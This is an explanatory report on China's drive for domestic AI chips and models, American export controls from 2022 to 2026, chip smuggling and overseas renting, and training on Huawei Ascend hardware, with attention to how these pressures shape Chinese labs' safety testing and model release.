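# China's drive for its own AI chips and models, and what it does to AI safety practice

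## Why China wants its own chips and models

China's government wants the country's artificial intelligence (AI) industry to run on Chinese chips and models. Officials call the wider goal self-reliance, which means making critical technology at home so that no foreign government can cut it off. The goal also covers machine tools, scientific instruments and basic software, and it predates ChatGPT. Since October 2022 it has also been a response to American export controls, the licensing rules the US government uses to try to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China.

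Most of the developers are companies, including large ones such as Alibaba and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. They decide how long to test a model before release, whether to publish it, and which requests it should refuse. Those decisions make up much of AI safety practice, the work of preventing harm from AI systems. This work includes stopping a chatbot from helping someone build a weapon and making sure that people can still correct or switch off a system that acts by itself. Self-reliance influences safety practice because it affects which chips a company can get, how fast the government wants results, and what the government allows.

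### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Those discussed here are mostly large language models, which produce text and computer code and can increasingly carry out tasks on a computer. Training sets the values of a very long list of numbers in the model, called its parameters or weights. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a huge general collection, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Smaller post-training stages then shape the model's skills and behavior, including what it refuses to do. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference. Every stage uses compute, the processing capacity that a developer must divide among training, testing and serving customers.

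Compute comes from AI chips, processors built for multiplying large grids of numbers. To train one frontier model, a developer links thousands of these chips and runs them for weeks or months. Each chip needs very fast memory right beside it, because the processor does no work while it waits for numbers. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States have supplied nearly all of this memory.

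Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that most leading laboratories use. It also supplies CUDA, the software programmers use to run code on those chips. Researchers usually work in general AI toolkits rather than programming the chip directly, and these toolkits call on Nvidia's libraries of finely tuned routines. A laboratory that moves to another maker's chip has to find or write substitutes for those routines, check that the results still match, and identify where the new hardware is slow.

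Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, manufactures them. TSMC buys its most important machines from ASML, a Dutch company that is so far the only commercial maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography equipment. Lithography uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the best machines of the previous type. Finer lines allow more transistors on a chip and reduce the power each one uses. To replace an Nvidia chip with a fully Chinese one, China therefore needs its own chip designer, software, factory, memory supplier and maker of EUV machines.

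By 2026 China had some of these. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, describe what they heard at the World AI Conference (WAIC), which Shanghai holds each July. Alvin Wang Graylin's Chinese contacts thought that usable Chinese-made EUV machines were about five years away. Practitioners told him that frontier training still relied largely on Nvidia-class hardware outside China, which companies use through partners abroad, and that chips from Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, were roughly two generations behind. These sources are unnamed, and several would like Washington to relax its rules, so their accounts are better evidence that China is behind than of how far behind it is.

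China also relied on foreign models, but only briefly. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues recount in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that many Chinese laboratories, caught out by ChatGPT in late 2022, began by building on Llama, whose weights the American company Meta had published. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model good enough to cause Nvidia the largest one-day loss of market value in American stock-market history. By that September, Alibaba's Qwen had passed Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. China therefore became self-reliant in models years before it could hope to be so in chips, and much of what follows comes from that mismatch.

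### From the 2017 plan to the plan now in force

Chinese technology companies were investing heavily in AI well before the government set targets for it (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018, *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*). On 20 July 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, released those targets in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Under this plan, Chinese AI was to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020 and lead in some technologies by 2025. By 2030, China was to be the world's "primary AI innovation center", with a core AI industry of more than 1 trillion yuan.

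DigiChina, a group that translates and studies Chinese technology policy, published a *Full Translation* (2017) of the plan. In it, the State Council admits that China trails developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips, and that its supply of top talent falls far short of demand. The State Council also wants AI development to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", and sets 2025 as the target for a first set of AI laws and the ability to assess and control AI security. The government had therefore stated both its worry about chips and its wish for control five years before the American chip controls.

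The worry became urgent in April 2018, when the US Commerce Department barred American firms from selling anything to ZTE for seven years. ZTE, a telephone-equipment company based in Shenzhen, was one of China's largest technology exporters. It had admitted in 2017 to shipping American technology to Iran in breach of sanctions, and the department found that it had then lied about disciplining the staff involved. ZTE depended on American chips and software, and within about four weeks of the ban it announced that it had stopped its main operations. President Trump then changed course, and in July the department lifted the ban, after ZTE had paid a fine of 1 billion dollars and placed another 400 million in escrow. An administrative order in Washington had brought the company close to collapse, and its survival had depended on the American president's decision.

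On 28 May 2018, while the ban was still in place, Xi Jinping addressed China's leading scientists and engineers. The next day the state-run *China Daily* reported his call for breakthroughs "in fields subject to other countries' control" (Hu, 2018, *Xi calls for breakthrough in technology*). The party journal *Qiushi* printed the speech in March 2021, including the line usually quoted in English as "core technology cannot be bought or begged for". The published translation, *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science* (Xi, 2021), says that core technologies "may not be available when needed, cannot be purchased when needed". The translators added the hedge "it is possible" in brackets before these words. Xi also lists high-end microchips among the bottlenecks and complains that others still control China's key technologies, using the Chinese phrase 受制于人, literally "to be under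 another's control".

In the same speech, Xi says that independent innovation happens "in an open environment" and tells the scientists to keep working with foreigners. Self-reliance in this sense is insurance against being cut off from foreign technology, so China can pursue it and still buy Nvidia chips for as long as anyone will sell them.

China's national legislature adopted the current 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, at the end of its session of 5 to 12 March 2026, according to the defence publisher Janes. In the plan, available in English from EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, as *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits, basic software and four other fields. It wants high-performance AI chips, dependable software to run them, and an "independent, controllable"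 combination of hardware and software. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society noted in the same collection that officials had drafted the earlier plan before the chip controls, when chips were part of ordinary industrial upgrading. Chips are now part of an attempt to own the whole chain from processor to application. Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy at Georgetown University, wrote that the plan, like many before it, is long on aspirations and short on specifics.

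American pressure, then, strengthened a goal that Beijing already had. This matters when tracing a change in safety practice to its cause. Looser export rules might help if a Chinese laboratory tests less because it lacks chips, but probably not if it tests less because the government wants fast results from a national industry, since the government already wanted those results in 2017.

### How the party-state steers private laboratories

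Companies with their own customers and investors develop most of China's AI models. The party-state, as scholars call the Communist Party and the government it runs, therefore has to influence these companies, and it has several ways to do so.

Chinese technology firms are getting more financial support. Triolo reported in DigiChina's forum that large Chinese banks had begun to expand lending to technology firms in March 2026, with some aiming to increase loans to innovative companies by around 30%. Loans to small and medium technology firms had already reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. The five-year plan adds a larger tax deduction for research spending, state-backed venture funds and easier access to the stock and bond markets.

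City and provincial governments supply much of the practical help. Graylin lists office space, fast-tracked logistics, some computing capacity and, often the most prized, access to local leaders. Those leaders' superiors judge them on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. Testing models well doesn't help an official on any of these measures, unless it prevents trouble serious enough to count as instability. Local enthusiasm has also produced waste. In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes how local governments raced to build data centres with little regard for demand or the electricity grid. She reads the new plan as Beijing's attempt to take back control over where computing capacity goes.

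The government is also a customer. In the text from EUCLERA, it promises to buy more "independently innovated products" and encourages public purchasing of computing services. For the maker of a second-best chip, a guaranteed buyer may be worth more than a subsidy, because engineers find and fix faults only once somebody uses the product. The planners say they want practical use to drive breakthroughs.

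Requiring permission to operate is a more coercive tool. Before a company can legally launch a model in China, it must file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of public AI services, and meet the CAC's standards, according to the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese official language and media. Under the new plan, the government intends to strengthen algorithm registration and the accompanying security assessments.

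State shareholdings are a less visible form of influence. Graylin found that both central and local governments were seeking stakes in start-ups. Founders with plans abroad resisted, because a state shareholder can deter foreign customers. Beijing is also reluctant to see leading firms list on foreign exchanges, which makes them more dependent on domestic capital.

Chinese officials also give companies informal instructions, which outsiders can rarely confirm. In July 2026 Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that officials had met large technology companies about restricting foreign access to China's best models. At about the same time, the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that nobody in government had pressed them to stop publishing models. He could not tell whether the laboratory heads did not know about the meetings, officials disagreed among themselves, or the restriction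 under discussion was narrower than it sounded.

The government also leaves companies some room to decide for themselves. Its new plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach on state-funded projects, and Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, sees a deliberate looseness in its regulation. She writes in DigiChina's forum that under what the planners call trigger-based regulation, officials let a technology develop and step in quickly once a concrete risk appears. She thinks this helped China's internet industry grow. It seems a reasonable way to handle dangers that build up slowly, but it is a poor way to handle those that arrive all at once, which include many of the harms that worry AI safety researchers.

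### Anquan, and the formula of equal emphasis

English has "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from enemies. Mandarin generally uses one word, anquan (安全), for both, so translators have to choose. A model contributes to anquan by refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent, and also by refusing to discuss Taiwanese democracy. A factory that no foreign government can shut down contributes to it too. Xi told the scientists in 2018 that China could guarantee its economic and defence security only by holding core technologies in its own hands. In this sense, a laboratory that replaces an American chip with a Chinese one makes the country safer, even if the quality of its tests falls.

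Observers disagree about which meaning dominates when officials speak of AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that officials have begun to use "AI safety" to cover the international field's concerns, including the most extreme. The China Media Project urges caution, because the list of 31 risks in the CAC's standards begins with violations of "core socialist values". Graylin's contacts close to the regulators leaned towards the same view, describing safety as security and control of information, with less attention to biological, chemical and similar misuse. They found little concern in the laboratories about loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily correct, although some Chinese safety institutes were taking it up. Xi closed his speech at the July 2026 conference by asking for better measures against loss of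 control. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because officials can add new risks to their list while still putting political ones first.

Official language also regularly pairs anquan with development. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces the pairing to a 2014 statement by Xi that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. He also finds it in China's main regulation on generative AI, under which the state is to "maintain equal emphasis on development and security". The pairing is one of the core principles of the 2026 plan. In Webster's reading, the leadership knows the two can conflict and insists on both anyway. The formula doesn't specify how to trade one against the other, such as how many weeks of delay a better test is worth, so the balance has to be decided model by model.

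### Four ways self-reliance could affect safety

A shortage of chips may reduce safety testing, because testing a model means running it many thousands of times on hardware that could be training the next version or serving customers. Several people in Chinese laboratories told Graylin that American restrictions make safety worse for this reason, and that companies short of resources are more likely to cut corners. The mechanism is plausible, but these people also want the chips, and Graylin found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own. A company with that attitude might use any extra chips for training. Comparing developers that have plenty of compute with developers that have little, under the same rules, would help show whether the shortage affects testing.

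Pressure to catch up could shorten the time between the end of training and release. Chorzempa noticed how often the planners use the word "accelerate", and the phrase "fierce international competition" appears in the plan. But being behind arguably makes a country safer. Webster says people in Silicon Valley put the leading open Chinese models roughly six months behind the leading American ones, and Chinese experts have told him that if AI systems become dangerous, the Americans will probably find out first. That would give Beijing time to react, but only while the gap lasts, and the policy is meant to close it. Do Chinese companies use those months, or do they release as soon as they can?

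Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, which means that the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model. Chip scarcity is part of the reason. Webster points out that limited access to semiconductors makes it hard for a Chinese start-up to serve its users while also training its next model, and publishing the weights shifts some of that work to other people's hardware. It also weakens safeguards. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can screen requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. It can't do this when others run the model themselves, and they can retrain it to remove the refusals it learned in post-training. Webster adds that some protections hold up better after release, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Outsiders can partly measure how many Chinese developers use them.

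Finally, the Chinese government has power over models made in China. It can decide what they may say before they launch, and Webster has no doubt that it could stop a company from publishing weights. So far it has used its power over content constantly, but it has let companies publish the weights of one strong model after another. It can already block a model because of its answers about Taiwan, and it could use the same staff and much the same paperwork to block one because of the information it can give about pathogens. Whether it does would depend on what officials test for and what they consider dangerous.

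## American chip controls and China's response, 2022 to 2026

### The first thresholds, and the chips Nvidia built to pass them

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began requiring a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China and made refusal the default. It also restricted chipmaking equipment. BIS later said the purpose was to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

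A chip needed a licence if it reached two limits at once. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. BIS later named this score total processing performance (TPP). Halving the bit length roughly doubles a chip's speed, so the score is about the same whichever number format the maker advertises. The second limit was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second on the links through which chips exchange data. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. It performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

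Nvidia therefore had to bring a chip below only one of the limits to sell it without a licence. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it also slowed the links on the much faster H100 to make the H800. Slower links delay training when thousands of chips work on one model, because the chips must keep exchanging partial results. But programmers can avoid some of the delay by having the chips calculate while data is in transit, as DeepSeek did when it trained its V3 model on H800s in 2024.

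BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the test of link speed. It also set limits for weaker chips, based partly on their performance per square millimetre of silicon, which in practice capped large chips like Nvidia's at a TPP of 2,400. The new rules also covered some Middle Eastern countries and the overseas operations of companies headquartered in China, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 is about 15% of the H100's, which makes it a poor chip for training. But the H20 was still good at inference, or running a model to answer users, because much of that time goes to reading weights from memory and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's.

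| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Barred at first, by case-by-case licence from January 2026 |

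In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor, to the list of restricted goods. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs told its clients that the rules issued that month aimed both to delay China's development of advanced AI and to impair its effort to build its own chip industry.

### Washington reverses over the H20, and Beijing turns it down

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence. The chip's TPP was within the limit, so the administration cited its memory and link speeds instead. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. In July, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of the revenue from these sales. Howard Lutnick, the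 commerce secretary, said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough to get its developers addicted to American technology, while keeping the better chips for itself.

Chinese officials had been trying to escape that sort of dependence since at least the ZTE ban. On 31 July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including ways to track the chip or disable it remotely. Nvidia denied building in either capability. The suspicion had some basis in American politics, since members of Congress were proposing to require exported chips to report their location. Nvidia has since built software that can do this, though Reuters found that the company opposed making the feature compulsory. Location reporting is one of the more promising American remedies for smuggling, but it also gives Beijing a reason to distrust legally imported chips.

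Over the following months Chinese officials went further. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. In November Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government had ordered state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case about projects further along. Nvidia sold about 50 million dollars' worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, a tiny fraction of its revenue.

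### The H200: licences in Washington, a warehouse in Hong Kong

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has the processing power of an H100 and more memory. BIS put this into a rule in January 2026, saying it would consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. This raised the highest TPP a Chinese buyer could hope to get almost ninefold. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity that American customers had bought for use in the United States, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the US government collected a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the country.

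Washington approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data that a House committee released in November 2026, as Reuters reported. Ten Chinese companies had approval to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

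Beijing let in far fewer. In July 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that officials had told companies they could buy limited numbers for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, and should prefer Chinese processors for inference. Some chips arrived in August under case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, and that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Chinese import approval, while several large internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each. The stockpile figure comes from two unnamed people and the delivery figure from one, but the American licensing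 data make a stockpile of that size plausible.

The companies clearly wanted more chips. One of CNA's sources said that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about 900,000 dollars) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that needs no special permission from Washington, at a combined list price above 35 billion dollars. For most of 2026, then, Beijing limited H200s in China more tightly than Washington did. If a Chinese laboratory says it has too few chips to test its models properly, its own government's decision may be the reason.

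The trade stopped, at least for a time, on 17 November 2026. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* noted that she gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but he soon returned to his post. Nvidia has not given up on the Chinese market. Liu's *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip* reported that two Nvidia employees said in August that the company planned to ship small batches of another chip tailored for China by the end of the year.

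### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Companies that couldn't buy the best chips legally had two other ways to use them. The first was smuggling, usually through firms in third countries. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American technology to China. Huang had said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling. On 3 December he told a Senate committee that he believed it happened, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a German article for investors.

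Nobody knows how many chips have gone this way. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips, which would draw more power than a typical nuclear reactor produces. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) explains part of the reasoning behind this estimate. Taiwan records server exports by destination, while China records imports by country of manufacture. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China, so most of these servers must arrive through somewhere else. Some may be ordinary servers, which fall under the same customs code and can legally travel the same way. But servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average declared value of 350,000 to 450,000 dollars, and Nanos and colleagues say that only AI servers cost that much.

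The prices are fairly persuasive evidence that restricted chips are getting through the controls. They are weaker evidence of how many, because an average can't distinguish a few very expensive machines from a larger number of moderately expensive ones. Much of the 1.5-gigawatt figure also rests on private sources, and SemiAnalysis sells this data to investors.

The second way was to rent chips. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS didn't specify whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that used it over the internet. Its older guidance on cloud computing suggested not, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Chinese companies acted on that reading. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's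 *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was among the largest customers of Oracle's and Google's clouds. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to address this with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it did not introduce a replacement for eighteen months. During that time, renting servers abroad became an ordinary way to build a leading Chinese model. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation says in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that, according to the White House, Moonshot AI trained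 its Kimi K3 model in Thailand on Nvidia GB300 servers, a newer generation than any Washington has agreed to sell to China.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued an interim final rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. Its stated aim, quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. Suppliers of such chips now need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that will give a company headquartered in China access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The same applies to companies headquartered in some two dozen other places under American arms restrictions. Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips concerned, including chips in separate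 data centres if these share their work "as a unified whole" (the rule, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

The threshold is easier to judge in chips. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. (Its brochures also give a figure twice as high, which applies only when a particular half of the numbers are zeros.) So:

- TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
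- chips at the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

That agrees with TechCrunch's figure of about 750, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeated. Newer chips use up the allowance faster. The next-generation B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 would reach the limit.

DeepSeek's V3 shows roughly what 758 chips can do. Its technical report puts training at 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. On 758 chips, that would take 2,788,000 ÷ 758 ≈ 3,678 hours, or 153 days, about five months. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, which at that rate would take a little under two months. The total excludes experiments and failed attempts before the final run, and V3 dates from December 2024. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips in one place, without a licence, to repeat in five months one of the best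 open models of two years ago. It can't train a current frontier model that way in any reasonable time. It could rent similar numbers of chips in several unconnected data centres, but that would help much less with one large training run than with serving customers or running tests.

The rule puts much of the burden on data centres and their suppliers. If an operator will not name its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier first resolves the doubt. The rule also covers a foreign firm that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. An operator that already serves Chinese companies on this scale has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that only rank or recommend products and content are exempt, which should help companies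 such as ByteDance with their older business. Almost any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs its own licence, unless the buyer is an American company whose supplier reports the sale each month (National Law Review (2026)).

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* points out that the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company may still rent chips in Virginia. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had asked Congress for a law on remote access, which suggests that it doubted its existing powers, and Congress has not finished passing one. BIS now says that large-scale renting to Chinese companies was already illegal under the 2023 rule, which surprised the many data-centre operators that had relied on its earlier guidance.

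It is unclear whether anyone will enforce the rule. BIS said, unusually for an agency, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of it, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will press hard now that Trump has helped Huang back into his job. Suppliers acted without waiting to see whether the rule would be enforced. By early December, according to Korean press reports cited by Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia had told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries. Nanos and colleagues also relay reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips and that banks had put loans on hold.

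### What the controls have achieved

The clearest effect is on computing power. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found that about three quarters of the computing power in known AI clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China. China's true share may be higher, because Epoch could identify only a minority of the world's clusters and Chinese owners have strong reasons to keep theirs secret. The count also goes by location, so it leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

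ChinaTalk estimated in November 2026 that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. In April it had put the overall share at more than a third. Much of the drop seems to come from a new estimation model rather than a real change, so these numbers are rough. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated 23%, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen*. It also expected renting to supply about half of the compute that China would add in 2027, in which case the November rule would threaten the growth of China's compute much more than its existing supply.

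China trails the United States by less in model capability than in chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one score and measures how long the best Chinese model took to match the score of the best American one. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones, regardless of where their makers are based. The two lags overlap a good deal because most of the strongest open models are Chinese.

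Both measures may make Chinese models look better than they are. A developer can train towards well-known benchmarks, and it can imitate a leading model's published answers for much less than the original model cost to create. Neither lag shows what effect the controls had, because nobody can observe how China would have done with unlimited Nvidia chips. One can say only that after four years of restrictions, China is still behind the United States, but not by years.

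Chinese founders blame limited access to advanced chips for much of their gap with American laboratories. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on these chips and had never been money. He also thought that Chinese laboratories needed about four times the compute of the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their methods and use of data were each half as efficient. DeepSeek's own work has since made that estimate look out of date. At an event in January 2026, Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu AI, warned that the gap with the United States might be widening. His company listed its shares in Hong Kong that week, so he had reason to sound optimistic. At the same event, Lin Junyang, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories could devote enormous amounts of compute to new research while his team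 used most of its own to meet demand.

### Do the controls buy time, or make the Chinese substitute permanent?

Supporters of the controls say that a lead of some months is worth having. According to ChinaTalk, the remote-access rule could add about six months to that lead if the Commerce Department enforces it. In an early sign of a slowdown, several Chinese laboratories are stretching the time between releases from six months to a year or more, according to an ABC News report cited in *Chip-Exportkontrollen*. The delay won't necessarily make their models safer, because testing and training need the same scarce chips.

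Huang, who opposes the controls, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He has long argued that keeping American companies out helps their Chinese competitors. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but the mechanism is real. Cutting off Nvidia gives Chinese chipmakers the steady customers that Beijing's purchasing policy is meant to provide, and laboratories that have already moved their software to Chinese chips have less reason to return to Nvidia.

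Selling American chips can keep China dependent on them, as Huang argues, only if Beijing lets the chips in. When Washington took his advice and offered the H20, Chinese officials told companies not to buy it. Washington then offered the far better H200, and Beijing left most of them in Hong Kong. It refused because it, too, understood that buying the chips would keep China dependent. American rules on finished chips therefore seem to have less influence over whether China builds its own than either side in Washington supposes, though they do affect how much compute Chinese laboratories have in the meantime. The controls on chipmaking machines and memory affect how good China's own chips can be, and a government could keep those controls while selling finished chips freely.

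Renting abroad was the exception to Beijing's policy. Chinese companies could train on the best American hardware in Malaysia or Thailand without filling China's own data centres with it, and officials accepted this and even told companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland. The November rule puts that arrangement at risk. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in response if the two governments couldn't settle the matter, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Chinese planners might privately welcome the rule, though, because it sends customers back to Chinese suppliers. Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of schedule.

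## Training and running models on Huawei chips

If Chinese companies lose the Nvidia chips they rent abroad, they will need Chinese chips to do the same work. Huawei's Ascend series is the main candidate, but so far Chinese companies use it much more for running models than for training them. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported in June that they had widely adopted domestic chips for inference, but that no developer was known to have pre-trained a top Chinese model on them. In September, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), said DeepSeek was planning to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models, while it and other leading laboratories still trained largely on Nvidia's.

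### Why inference moved first

A company can serve its users from many separate copies of a model, each on its own group of chips. DeepSeek, for instance, runs its V4.1 Flash model on groups of 64 Huawei cards. If one card fails, only the users served by that group have to wait while the operator restarts it. Huawei's 950DT also suits inference because, like Nvidia's H20, it has fast memory relative to its arithmetic speed. It reads its memory at 4 terabytes a second, half the speed of Nvidia's GB200, but has less than a quarter of the GB200's arithmetic speed.

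In training, the chips have to combine their results before the next step can begin, so the slowest chip or link limits the speed of the whole cluster. Breakdowns also matter more. If each chip failed once in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, a cluster of 8,192 chips would have a failure about every six hours, and each failure would stop the run until the cluster reloaded its last saved state.

Training also needs far more memory than running a model. The usual method stores three extra four-byte numbers for every parameter. For a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, that comes to 19.2 terabytes, enough to fill 300 chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each, not counting the training data.

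The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute measured some of this overhead in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical report on further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei's older Ascend 910C chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and a mixture-of-experts design, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many specialized sub-networks. Before the engineers tuned the system, communication between chips took up 52% of the working time. Nearly half of that communication time went to combining partial results. Another 37% of it went to passing data from one group of layers to the next, and much of that was spent waiting.

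Engineers measure such losses by model FLOPs utilization, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into arithmetic the model needs. The Shenzhen team got 11.67% with the publicly available recipe and 34.22% after much work. Meta reported 38% to 43% when it trained Llama 3 on Nvidia's H100s, though that model's simpler design makes high utilization easier. So the 910C can do this work reasonably well, but the team first had to nearly triple its speed through software.

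### Moving a model from CUDA to CANN

Huawei's counterpart to CUDA is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks). It includes a library of prewritten routines, a compiler, and software for passing data between chips. Researchers can leave their programs mostly unchanged, because most of the porting happens in the software beneath them.

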